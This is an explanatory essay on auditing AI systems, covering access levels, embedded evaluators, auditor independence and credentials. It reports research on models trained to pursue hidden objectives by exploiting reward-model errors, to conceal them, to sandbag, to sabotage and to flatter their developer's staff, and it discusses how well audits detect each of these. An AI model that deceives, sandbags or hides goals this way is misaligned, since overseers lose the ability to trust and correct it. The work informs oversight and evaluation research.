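The researchers who audited the hospital algorithm needed patients' medical records, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own logs. Neither could have learned the same things by questioning a model. An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what others agree to share. Accountability auditors mostly ask for records of decisions about people, while frontier auditors mostly ask for a closer look at the model and its training.

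### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and can fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

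Black-box access is enough for a controlled comparison, such as submitting the same résumé under different names. *Auditing AI* (Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues) likens this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. Much of what an auditor can learn depends on which version of the model they can query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in black-box access several privileges that ordinary customers rarely have, such as the model's raw written reasoning, a version without safety training, and a switch that turns off the filters. These help an auditor determine whether a model is refusing to do a task or is unable to do it.

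Auditors can get a limited view inside a model by seeing the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer 2% of the time, an auditor who asks 60 times has about a 30% chance of never seeing that answer, but could read the 2% directly from the probabilities. This works less well for long tasks, which a model can complete in countless ways.

Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safeguards. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The experiments were in controlled settings,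 and nobody has yet compared the method properly with the alternatives.

An auditor with access to the weights and activations can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect examples in which it didn't pander. If a classifier trained on the model's activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to their politics.

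An auditor can't tell from training data alone whether a hiring system is fair, because a developer could build either a fair or a discriminatory system from the same data, as Cen and colleagues point out. Training data is more useful for tracing a fault to its source. Documents about how a product runs can also improve the auditor's queries. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. The tests' average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though the measured rate of cheating did not change significantly.

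Outcome logs, which record decisions about real people, are hard to place in this scheme because they often belong to the organisation using the system, not its developer. An auditor who can link these records to each person's race or sex can calculate an impact ratio. If the auditor also has data on later outcomes, they can check whether the decisions were accurate for each group.

### The argument against black-box audits

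Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. They choose the ones they expect to matter, and so tend to miss failures with unusual triggers.
2. This choice can mislead them. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while still reasoning in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can fix only the answers the auditor will see.
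3. Outputs reveal little about causes. The auditor can't examine the model separately from its filters, and models' explanations of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful.
4. Internals and documents fill many of these gaps. Some black-box attacks even work by estimating, over many queries, information that white-box access would supply at once.
5. Companies can provide this access without an unacceptable risk of leaks.
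6. A weak audit can be worse than none, because it may give regulators and the public false confidence.

They conclude that auditors must disclose what access they had, and that anyone who wants more scrutiny should provide more access. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for this disclosure that covers what documents the auditors received and whether anything was off limits.

The argument is strongest against an audit that finds nothing. It is much weaker against one that finds a fault, because a failure that others can reproduce is real however the auditor found it. *Gender Shades* and Sweeney's study of Google's advertisements both relied on outputs alone. Cen and colleagues consider black-box access more than enough in many cases. It is also often the only kind available to auditors the company has not invited, though they may need legal protection.

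Even with white-box access, a clean result doesn't rule out a problem. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, so an auditor may look in the right place and fail to recognise the problem.

### Leaks and costs

Companies worry that auditors could leak what they see. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. An evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, misuse a version without safeguards, or carry know-how from one client to a competitor. In theory, someone with unlimited queries could also reconstruct the model, so Cen and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries.

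To limit the danger, Casper and colleagues would let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they suggest a secure room at the company, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues mention "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

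These precedents make secrecy a weak reason for refusing all deeper access, but practical problems remain. Casper and colleagues concede that researchers are still working out how to design an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. Access also takes up company staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation may delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the auditor may end up assessing a version that customers never use.

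### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested how well auditors could find a problem without knowing what it was. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The objective concerned a common stage of training in which a second model, the reward model, scores the answers of the model being trained. The researchers trained the target on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

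*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth team, which could only query the model, failed.

The result shows that people can find a concealed objective without being told what to look for. It only loosely supports Casper and colleagues, because just four teams took part and auditors differ in skill. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success can't show which mattered more. The data included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting, a clue that an auditor might not have if a developer had created a hidden objective by accident.

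Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to interpret its internals. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the figures.

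Queries alone could have given auditors a lead on the original model. When they used a black-box technique that had the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed information about the reward model's errors. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the target from an openly available model and found that this technique almost never worked once they had trained the model to conceal its objective. They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the errors, but they did not run a new game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

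### When looking inside did not help

*AuditBench* gives a less favourable picture of white-box access. It tested how well an AI investigator with different tools could find 14 kinds of behaviour planted in 56 models. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining or altering a model's internals helped on some models but never matched the best black-box tools overall. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

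One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find it. A black-box tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

This is good evidence that more access doesn't automatically produce a better audit. The investigator often had a useful clue but failed to understand it, and a stronger model or a human expert might have done better. The investigator also had no access to the training data, which had been important in Anthropic's earlier experiment. *AuditBench* therefore provides evidence about the value of seeing a model's internals, but doesn't show how much documents and data would have added.

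What auditors need to see also depends on how much a model conceals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. They gave these and two other models to an Anthropic researcher and an automated tester. Using only the models' behaviour, the researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated tester's summary flagged only one saboteur, and the researcher found the others by reading individual transcripts.

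*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with models trained to hide their abilities. The auditors misclassified most of the models, even with access to activations. Fine-tuning helped more. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that was hiding one, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding an ability therefore has a particularly good reason to ask for fine-tuning.

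### Records that are not in the weights

Two employers can use the same model and end up with very different shortlists. The weights are identical, so an auditor can't tell by inspecting them which employer's process disadvantages women. To find out, the auditor needs to know who applied, whom each employer selected and which group each applicant belongs to.

These records are often scattered. A software vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues had a vendor's own data but still did not know the race of many applicants or the employers' final decisions. Access to the model's internals would not have provided either.

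Data on later outcomes is even scarcer. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have done. The hospital study was unusual because patients' later health was recorded whether or not they had entered the programme. An auditor of a hiring tool may be able to show only that selection rates differ, not how many good candidates the tool rejected.

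Internals can still help once an auditor has found a disparity. Karvonen and Marks, for example, repaired a biased model by changing its internals. Frontier auditors sometimes need logs as much as accountability auditors do, because they could not have learned from a model's weights that it had already broken into another company's systems.

| Audit question | Access the auditor needs | Who usually holds it |
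|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat matching résumés differently when only the name changes? | Queries with controlled inputs, ideally using the employer's real instructions | Developer or software vendor |
| Does an employer select one group less often? | Decisions joined to group membership | Employer, vendor and applicants |
| Does a tool reject people who would have done the job well? | Decisions, group membership and later outcomes | Employer in part; for rejected applicants, often nobody |
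| Can the model help with a cyberattack? | Queries to a version without filters, with suitable tools and enough time | Developer |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning, and perhaps activations | Developer |
| Does it have an objective nobody intended? | Queries if it isn't concealing the objective; otherwise probably training data or internals too | Developer |
| Why did the system fail? | Internals, training data and records of how people used it | Developer and deployer |
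| Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Documents, records of decisions and interviews | Developer |

Outsiders rarely get everything in the middle column. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. Auditors can also work with the developer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems, found that developers were involved in 46.6% of audits, especially those that required data or parts of the model. Developer involvement makes the audit possible but gives the developer more influence over it.

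### Who has a right to look

Frontier evaluators have mostly had to accept whatever access a company offered. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires "appropriate" access to the model, but doesn't define what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to clarify the term. Black-box access with minimal information might suffice for a minor update to an existing model, and grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in ability. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

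The European Commission can now demand far more than companies have usually volunteered. The EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a developer can be fined for failing to provide access, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission adopted this final regulation on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

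Under the regulation, the Commission may request source code, weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can order it to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. Each request must suit the purpose of the evaluation and specify the access required.

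Uuk (2026) had welcomed most of these powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, when they appeared in a draft in March. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued that a developer who can watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. He also asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, and for an explicit right to access versions without safety measures. The final article on access contains neither. Its wording is probably broad enough to cover such versions, particularly if employees use them, but a developer could dispute that.

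The regulation's powers apply only to evaluations of general-purpose models, and they belong to the Commission. The regulation does not entitle a rejected applicant, or a researcher acting for one, to see an employer's hiring records.

Its article on access also lists technical means and does not mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Chiodo thinks would threaten the evaluators' independence.

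Chiodo's comparison is exaggerated, since auditors can search a million documents, and increasingly have AI to help them. But an engineer can tell an auditor which of those documents mattered, or mention a test that the team dropped and never wrote up. Casper and colleagues count technical help from a developer's staff as a form of outside-the-box access. Staff can be mistaken or protect their employer, though, so the auditor still needs records to check their answers against. The same applies to a hiring audit, where a recruiter may sincerely say she reads every application while the logs show she opens only the top ten.

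## What makes an auditor independent

Frontier evaluators usually get their access from the company they are examining, and the company can withdraw it. This is one way in which an auditor can lack independence, but people who call for independent auditors often mean something else, such as who pays. The word covers at least five conditions, and an auditor can meet some without meeting the others:

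- The auditor has no ownership or employment tie to the audited party.
- The auditor takes no payment from the audited party.
- The auditor chooses which questions to ask.
- The auditor can publish its findings without the audited party's permission.
- The auditor does not rely on the audited party's goodwill for access next time.

Most definitions cover only some of these. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that outside assessments can add "methodological independence", a phrase that covers how an assessor works but not who pays or who publishes. Writers disagree about whether a paid outsider counts as a third party, so *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking at the specific arrangements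 instead of the label.

### Four auditors compared

| | Uninvited academic or journalist | Paid bias auditor | Contracted frontier evaluator | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ownership or employment tie | Usually | Usually | Usually, though staff move between evaluators and developers | Same, but works in the company's offices |
| No payment from the audited party | Yes | No | Varies | METR took no fee from Anthropic, only free use of its models |
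| Chooses the questions | Yes, within what outsiders can see | Hardly, if a law fixes the calculation | In part | Within a broad agreed role |
| Free to publish | Yes, but may face legal threats | Usually the client publishes | Depends on the contract | At Anthropic, yes, apart from redactions |
| No reliance on future access | Yes, for products anyone can use | No, and wants repeat work | No | No |

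Uninvited auditors come closest to full independence, but they face more legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop called for legal protections for outside evaluators. Independent auditors also can't control how companies use their work. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that advertised its product as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a method the ACLU had designed to criticise face recognition. The claim left out the legal disputes over where Clearview got its photographs.

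If the law prescribes how to calculate the impact ratio, a bias auditor paid by the client has little room to favor the client, since anyone with the same data should get the same result. The auditor can still be lenient about the data. In the pymetrics study, for example, pooling many jobs hid clear disparities in some of them.

The contracted frontier evaluator has more room for judgement, so its contract terms matter more. METR could state its own conclusion about GPT-5, but the text needed OpenAI's approval.

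### Why access and independence pull apart

Among these four auditors, those with more access tend to be less independent, mainly because companies grant most access voluntarily. A developer may stop working with an evaluator that embarrasses it, and doesn't have to explain why.

Auditors can avoid this trade-off if their access doesn't depend on the company they are auditing. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, got their patient records from a hospital, not from the software's manufacturer. Governments can also compel access by law. The European Commission can demand a model's weights from an unwilling developer, and Raji and colleagues' survey of other industries includes public agencies that inspect nursing homes.

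Compulsion has its own limits. Raji and colleagues found that public inspectors are short-staffed and tend to follow up complaints or signs of risk rather than inspect everyone. Legal powers also can't make employees of the audited organization speak candidly. An auditor who wants candor has to spend time with them, and may come to like them. No statute can remove this second source of the trade-off, and critics of embedded evaluation have concentrated on it.

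### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would report incidents, help assess how the company trains its models, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would have the right to publish. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

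Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the set-up was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators can come to see things as the company does without being bribed or threatened. Chiodo said this might happen as auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and end up having to criticise people who are almost their friends.

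In the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. Gyges also rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

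A company that voluntarily hosts embedded evaluators can end the arrangement at will, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly addressed this problem in November by listing embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If Congress made embedding compulsory, companies could no longer end it at will, although they might still choose whom to admit.

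Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms for METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

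According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

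The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by warning that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Edwards had predicted in September that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and this explanation is at least partly commercial, though someone worried about a race between AI companies might also accept it.

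For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. The work began in August, so the parties had probably agreed to this before the October terms existed. If so, the heavy redactions don't show how the October terms will work. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that they are taking the conclusions largely on trust.

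The access also let METR see things that no uninvited auditor could have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, which METR read. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

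METR also disagreed with its host on a more serious point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's complete control would very likely not have published that. The review is weaker evidence against cultural capture, because a captured evaluator could dispute a threshold and still share the company's general view of which risks are acceptable.

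### The Forum's conditions

Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how embedding should work. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomes embedding and sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them.
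2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and any redaction process should have a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.
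5. Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter forbids only payment that depends on the findings, so an evaluator could still get all its income from the companies it examines. The ban on other significant business is harder for a large consultancy to meet than for a non-profit. The condition on retaliation doesn't mention its simplest form, which is to invite a different evaluator next time.

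Signers come from both communities. Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for warning about the most advanced AI, signed alongside Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*, and Miranda Bogen of CDT. Several signers run organisations that companies might embed.

The Forum already had a more detailed standard, AEF-1, published in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

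### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions whether the Forum's twelve members are independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a large share of the work on AI risk. CDT is one of the few exceptions he names.

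Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published everything about a potential conflict. He asks readers to imagine the same structure with BP and Shell as the companies and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

He doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed, and says his point is about the structure and whether the public can trust it. The oil comparison is also imperfect. A donor with shares in an AI company gains if evaluators approve its products, but many of these donors give because they fear AI, and might prefer evaluators who find danger. Either preference could affect which risks evaluators study. People harmed by a hiring product have reason to care about this even if every published result is accurate.

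People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read its 19 pages and wrote a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1.

The clearest gap concerns employment. AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks, but the checklist had no question that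 would reveal them.

A second gap is that AEF-1 bars the examined company from controlling the evaluator but requires only that a competitor's stake be disclosed. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He notes that American heart-disease specialists who write treatment guidelines treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant and don't let anyone with such a tie vote on the recommendations it affects.

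Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' hope of future access. He illustrates several gaps with Raggedy Ann and Andy, the American storybook dolls. Andy gives his sister Ann his shares in their AI company, starts an evaluation firm with money from the company's main investor, and accepts a job from her while he is evaluating her. Andy also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

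The Forum could close most of these gaps by also asking about the past four years, job discussions and what the evaluator's donors own. A ban on recent employees would have a bigger downside, since many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies. Disclosing an evaluator's hope for future access would tell readers nothing new, because nearly every frontier evaluator has it. To remove the pressure that hope creates, someone other than the developer has to choose the next auditor.

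### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

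Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air, but in the back-checks, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole difference.

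The plants' average emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. This modest drop came mostly from the worst polluters. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so they could not fully separate the effect of each change.

A bias audit is fairly similar to a Gujarat audit. A city could collect a fee from every employer that uses a hiring tool, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the impact ratios. This might help less than it did in Gujarat because New York's law sets no passing score, though an employer may still want a flattering figure in case a rejected applicant sues.

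The Gujarat experiment transfers less well to frontier models. Only a few organisations can evaluate them, so an evaluator assigned at random would often be one the developer already knew. A second laboratory could back-check a particular result, such as how often a model completes a hacking task, but it couldn't re-measure METR's judgement that a catastrophic risk is low. Two careful teams might honestly disagree about that judgement, and paying them more when they agree would reward conformity, not accuracy. Gujarat's auditors also compared their readings with a limit set by the state, whereas frontier developers have written most of their own thresholds. The experiment dealt with commercial pressure, so it offers little guidance on how friendship or the prospect of a job might influence an auditor.

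### Who should choose and pay

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors as a neutral intermediary. Companies would no longer pay their auditors directly, and auditors would have less reason to worry about being invited back. However, the fee scheme is opt-in, so the developers that most need an audit could stay out unless they had another reason to join. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse could be exposed to the same influence.

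Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV organisations, which grew out of steam boiler inspection, as a model. It argues for creating similar trusted assessors before AI causes its first disaster.

Under a licensing scheme, the government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts that private verifiers may understand the technology better than a government agency does. It objects that, in the leading proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO. Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors under the old system. A regulator could revoke the licence of an IVO that was too lenient, but only if it noticed the leniency. It can check a pollution audit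 by sending someone to take another reading, but when the risk is a rare catastrophe, a lenient IVO could keep its clients happy for years before anyone found out.

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The developer might still pay for the assessment through its premium, but the insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a reason to be strict that an IVO lacks.

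The incentive is strongest for losses that are large enough to matter and small enough for the insurer to pay. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so damage beyond what would bankrupt it gives it no extra reason for caution. Insurance would also do little about harms that seldom lead to claims. An applicant who never learns why a hiring product rejected her is unlikely to sue, so the insurer has little reason to investigate.

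None of these schemes would necessarily bring in new people. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was once a founding adviser to Transluce, also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. A clearinghouse that accredits only the existing evaluators would not change their social ties or donors, though it could refuse to assign an auditor who had recently worked for the developer.

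Changing who pays an auditor doesn't give it the right to publish its findings. An insurer could keep its assessment confidential, and an IVO could report only to the government. CDT warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A developer would already have much of that protection if it could advertise its certificate while the findings stayed private.

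## Who is competent to audit: certified professionals or specialist laboratories

The White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an external auditor, as Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026), so the six companies could each hire an accounting firm, a research laboratory or almost anyone else. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes a little further. It will require the largest AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, by an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in frontier-model safety. But Malackowski and Malackowski observe in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the law sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board.

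An auditor can be independent without being competent. People currently accept an auditor's competence on two different grounds. Professional auditors have passed examinations, follow a code of conduct and answer to a body that can discipline them, while specialist laboratories have a record of research and have shown that they can test frontier models.

### What the professional credentials test

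A person earns certification by showing a certifying body that they meet set criteria. Accreditation applies to organisations, and means that an official body has confirmed they are competent to certify others or to carry out tests.

ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers individuals a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques (ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). It has 90 questions and lasts two and a half hours (Training Camp's *The Advanced in AI Audit Certification Explained*). Holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, without retaking the exam (O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*).

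Candidates for ISACA's certificate must already hold a recognised qualification in accounting, internal audit or information-systems audit. They also need experience in IT audit or advisory work, but only "some technical experience with AI systems", according to ISACA's brochure. A researcher who has tested frontier models for years could not get the certificate without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant.

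ForHumanity and BABL AI run their own schemes to train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. In September 2025 the UK government found that no existing certificate in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. A client who hires a certified AI auditor therefore also has to judge the certifier's reputation.

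Accreditation of firms is also new. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, ANAB, an American accreditation body, first accredited a firm to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in September 2024. The accredited firm, Schellman, later became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance.

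In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 adds technical tests. Fieldguide (2026), an audit-software company whose own agents passed them, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with retesting at least quarterly. These tests partly answer the complaint that accountants check only paperwork. However, Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners present the result as a review of business risk. Such a review would be useful to a company buying a customer-service agent, but it doesn't replace a test of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

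Accountants can also point to inspections of their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks a sample of American financial audits. In 2025 its inspectors found significantly fewer audits that lacked enough evidence for the firm's opinion than in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA runs peer reviews that cover SOC 2 work. A partner signs each financial audit, so a regulator knows whom to hold responsible for a careless one. None of these inspectors specialises in frontier models, but nobody collects comparable figures on the laboratories that test those models.

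### How specialist laboratories earn their standing

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have no licence to evaluate frontier models, because no one issues such licences. Other researchers trust them because they publish work that others can read and criticise, such as METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete or Transluce's study of how models respond to different users. Government institutes do have official status, but the UK AI Security Institute's reputation among researchers also rests on its experiments, such as its auditing game with models trained to hide their abilities.

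A research record is harder to fake than attendance at a course. But a laboratory needs unreleased models to build the most relevant part of that record, and the developers usually decide who gets access. A capable new laboratory may therefore struggle to prove its competence.

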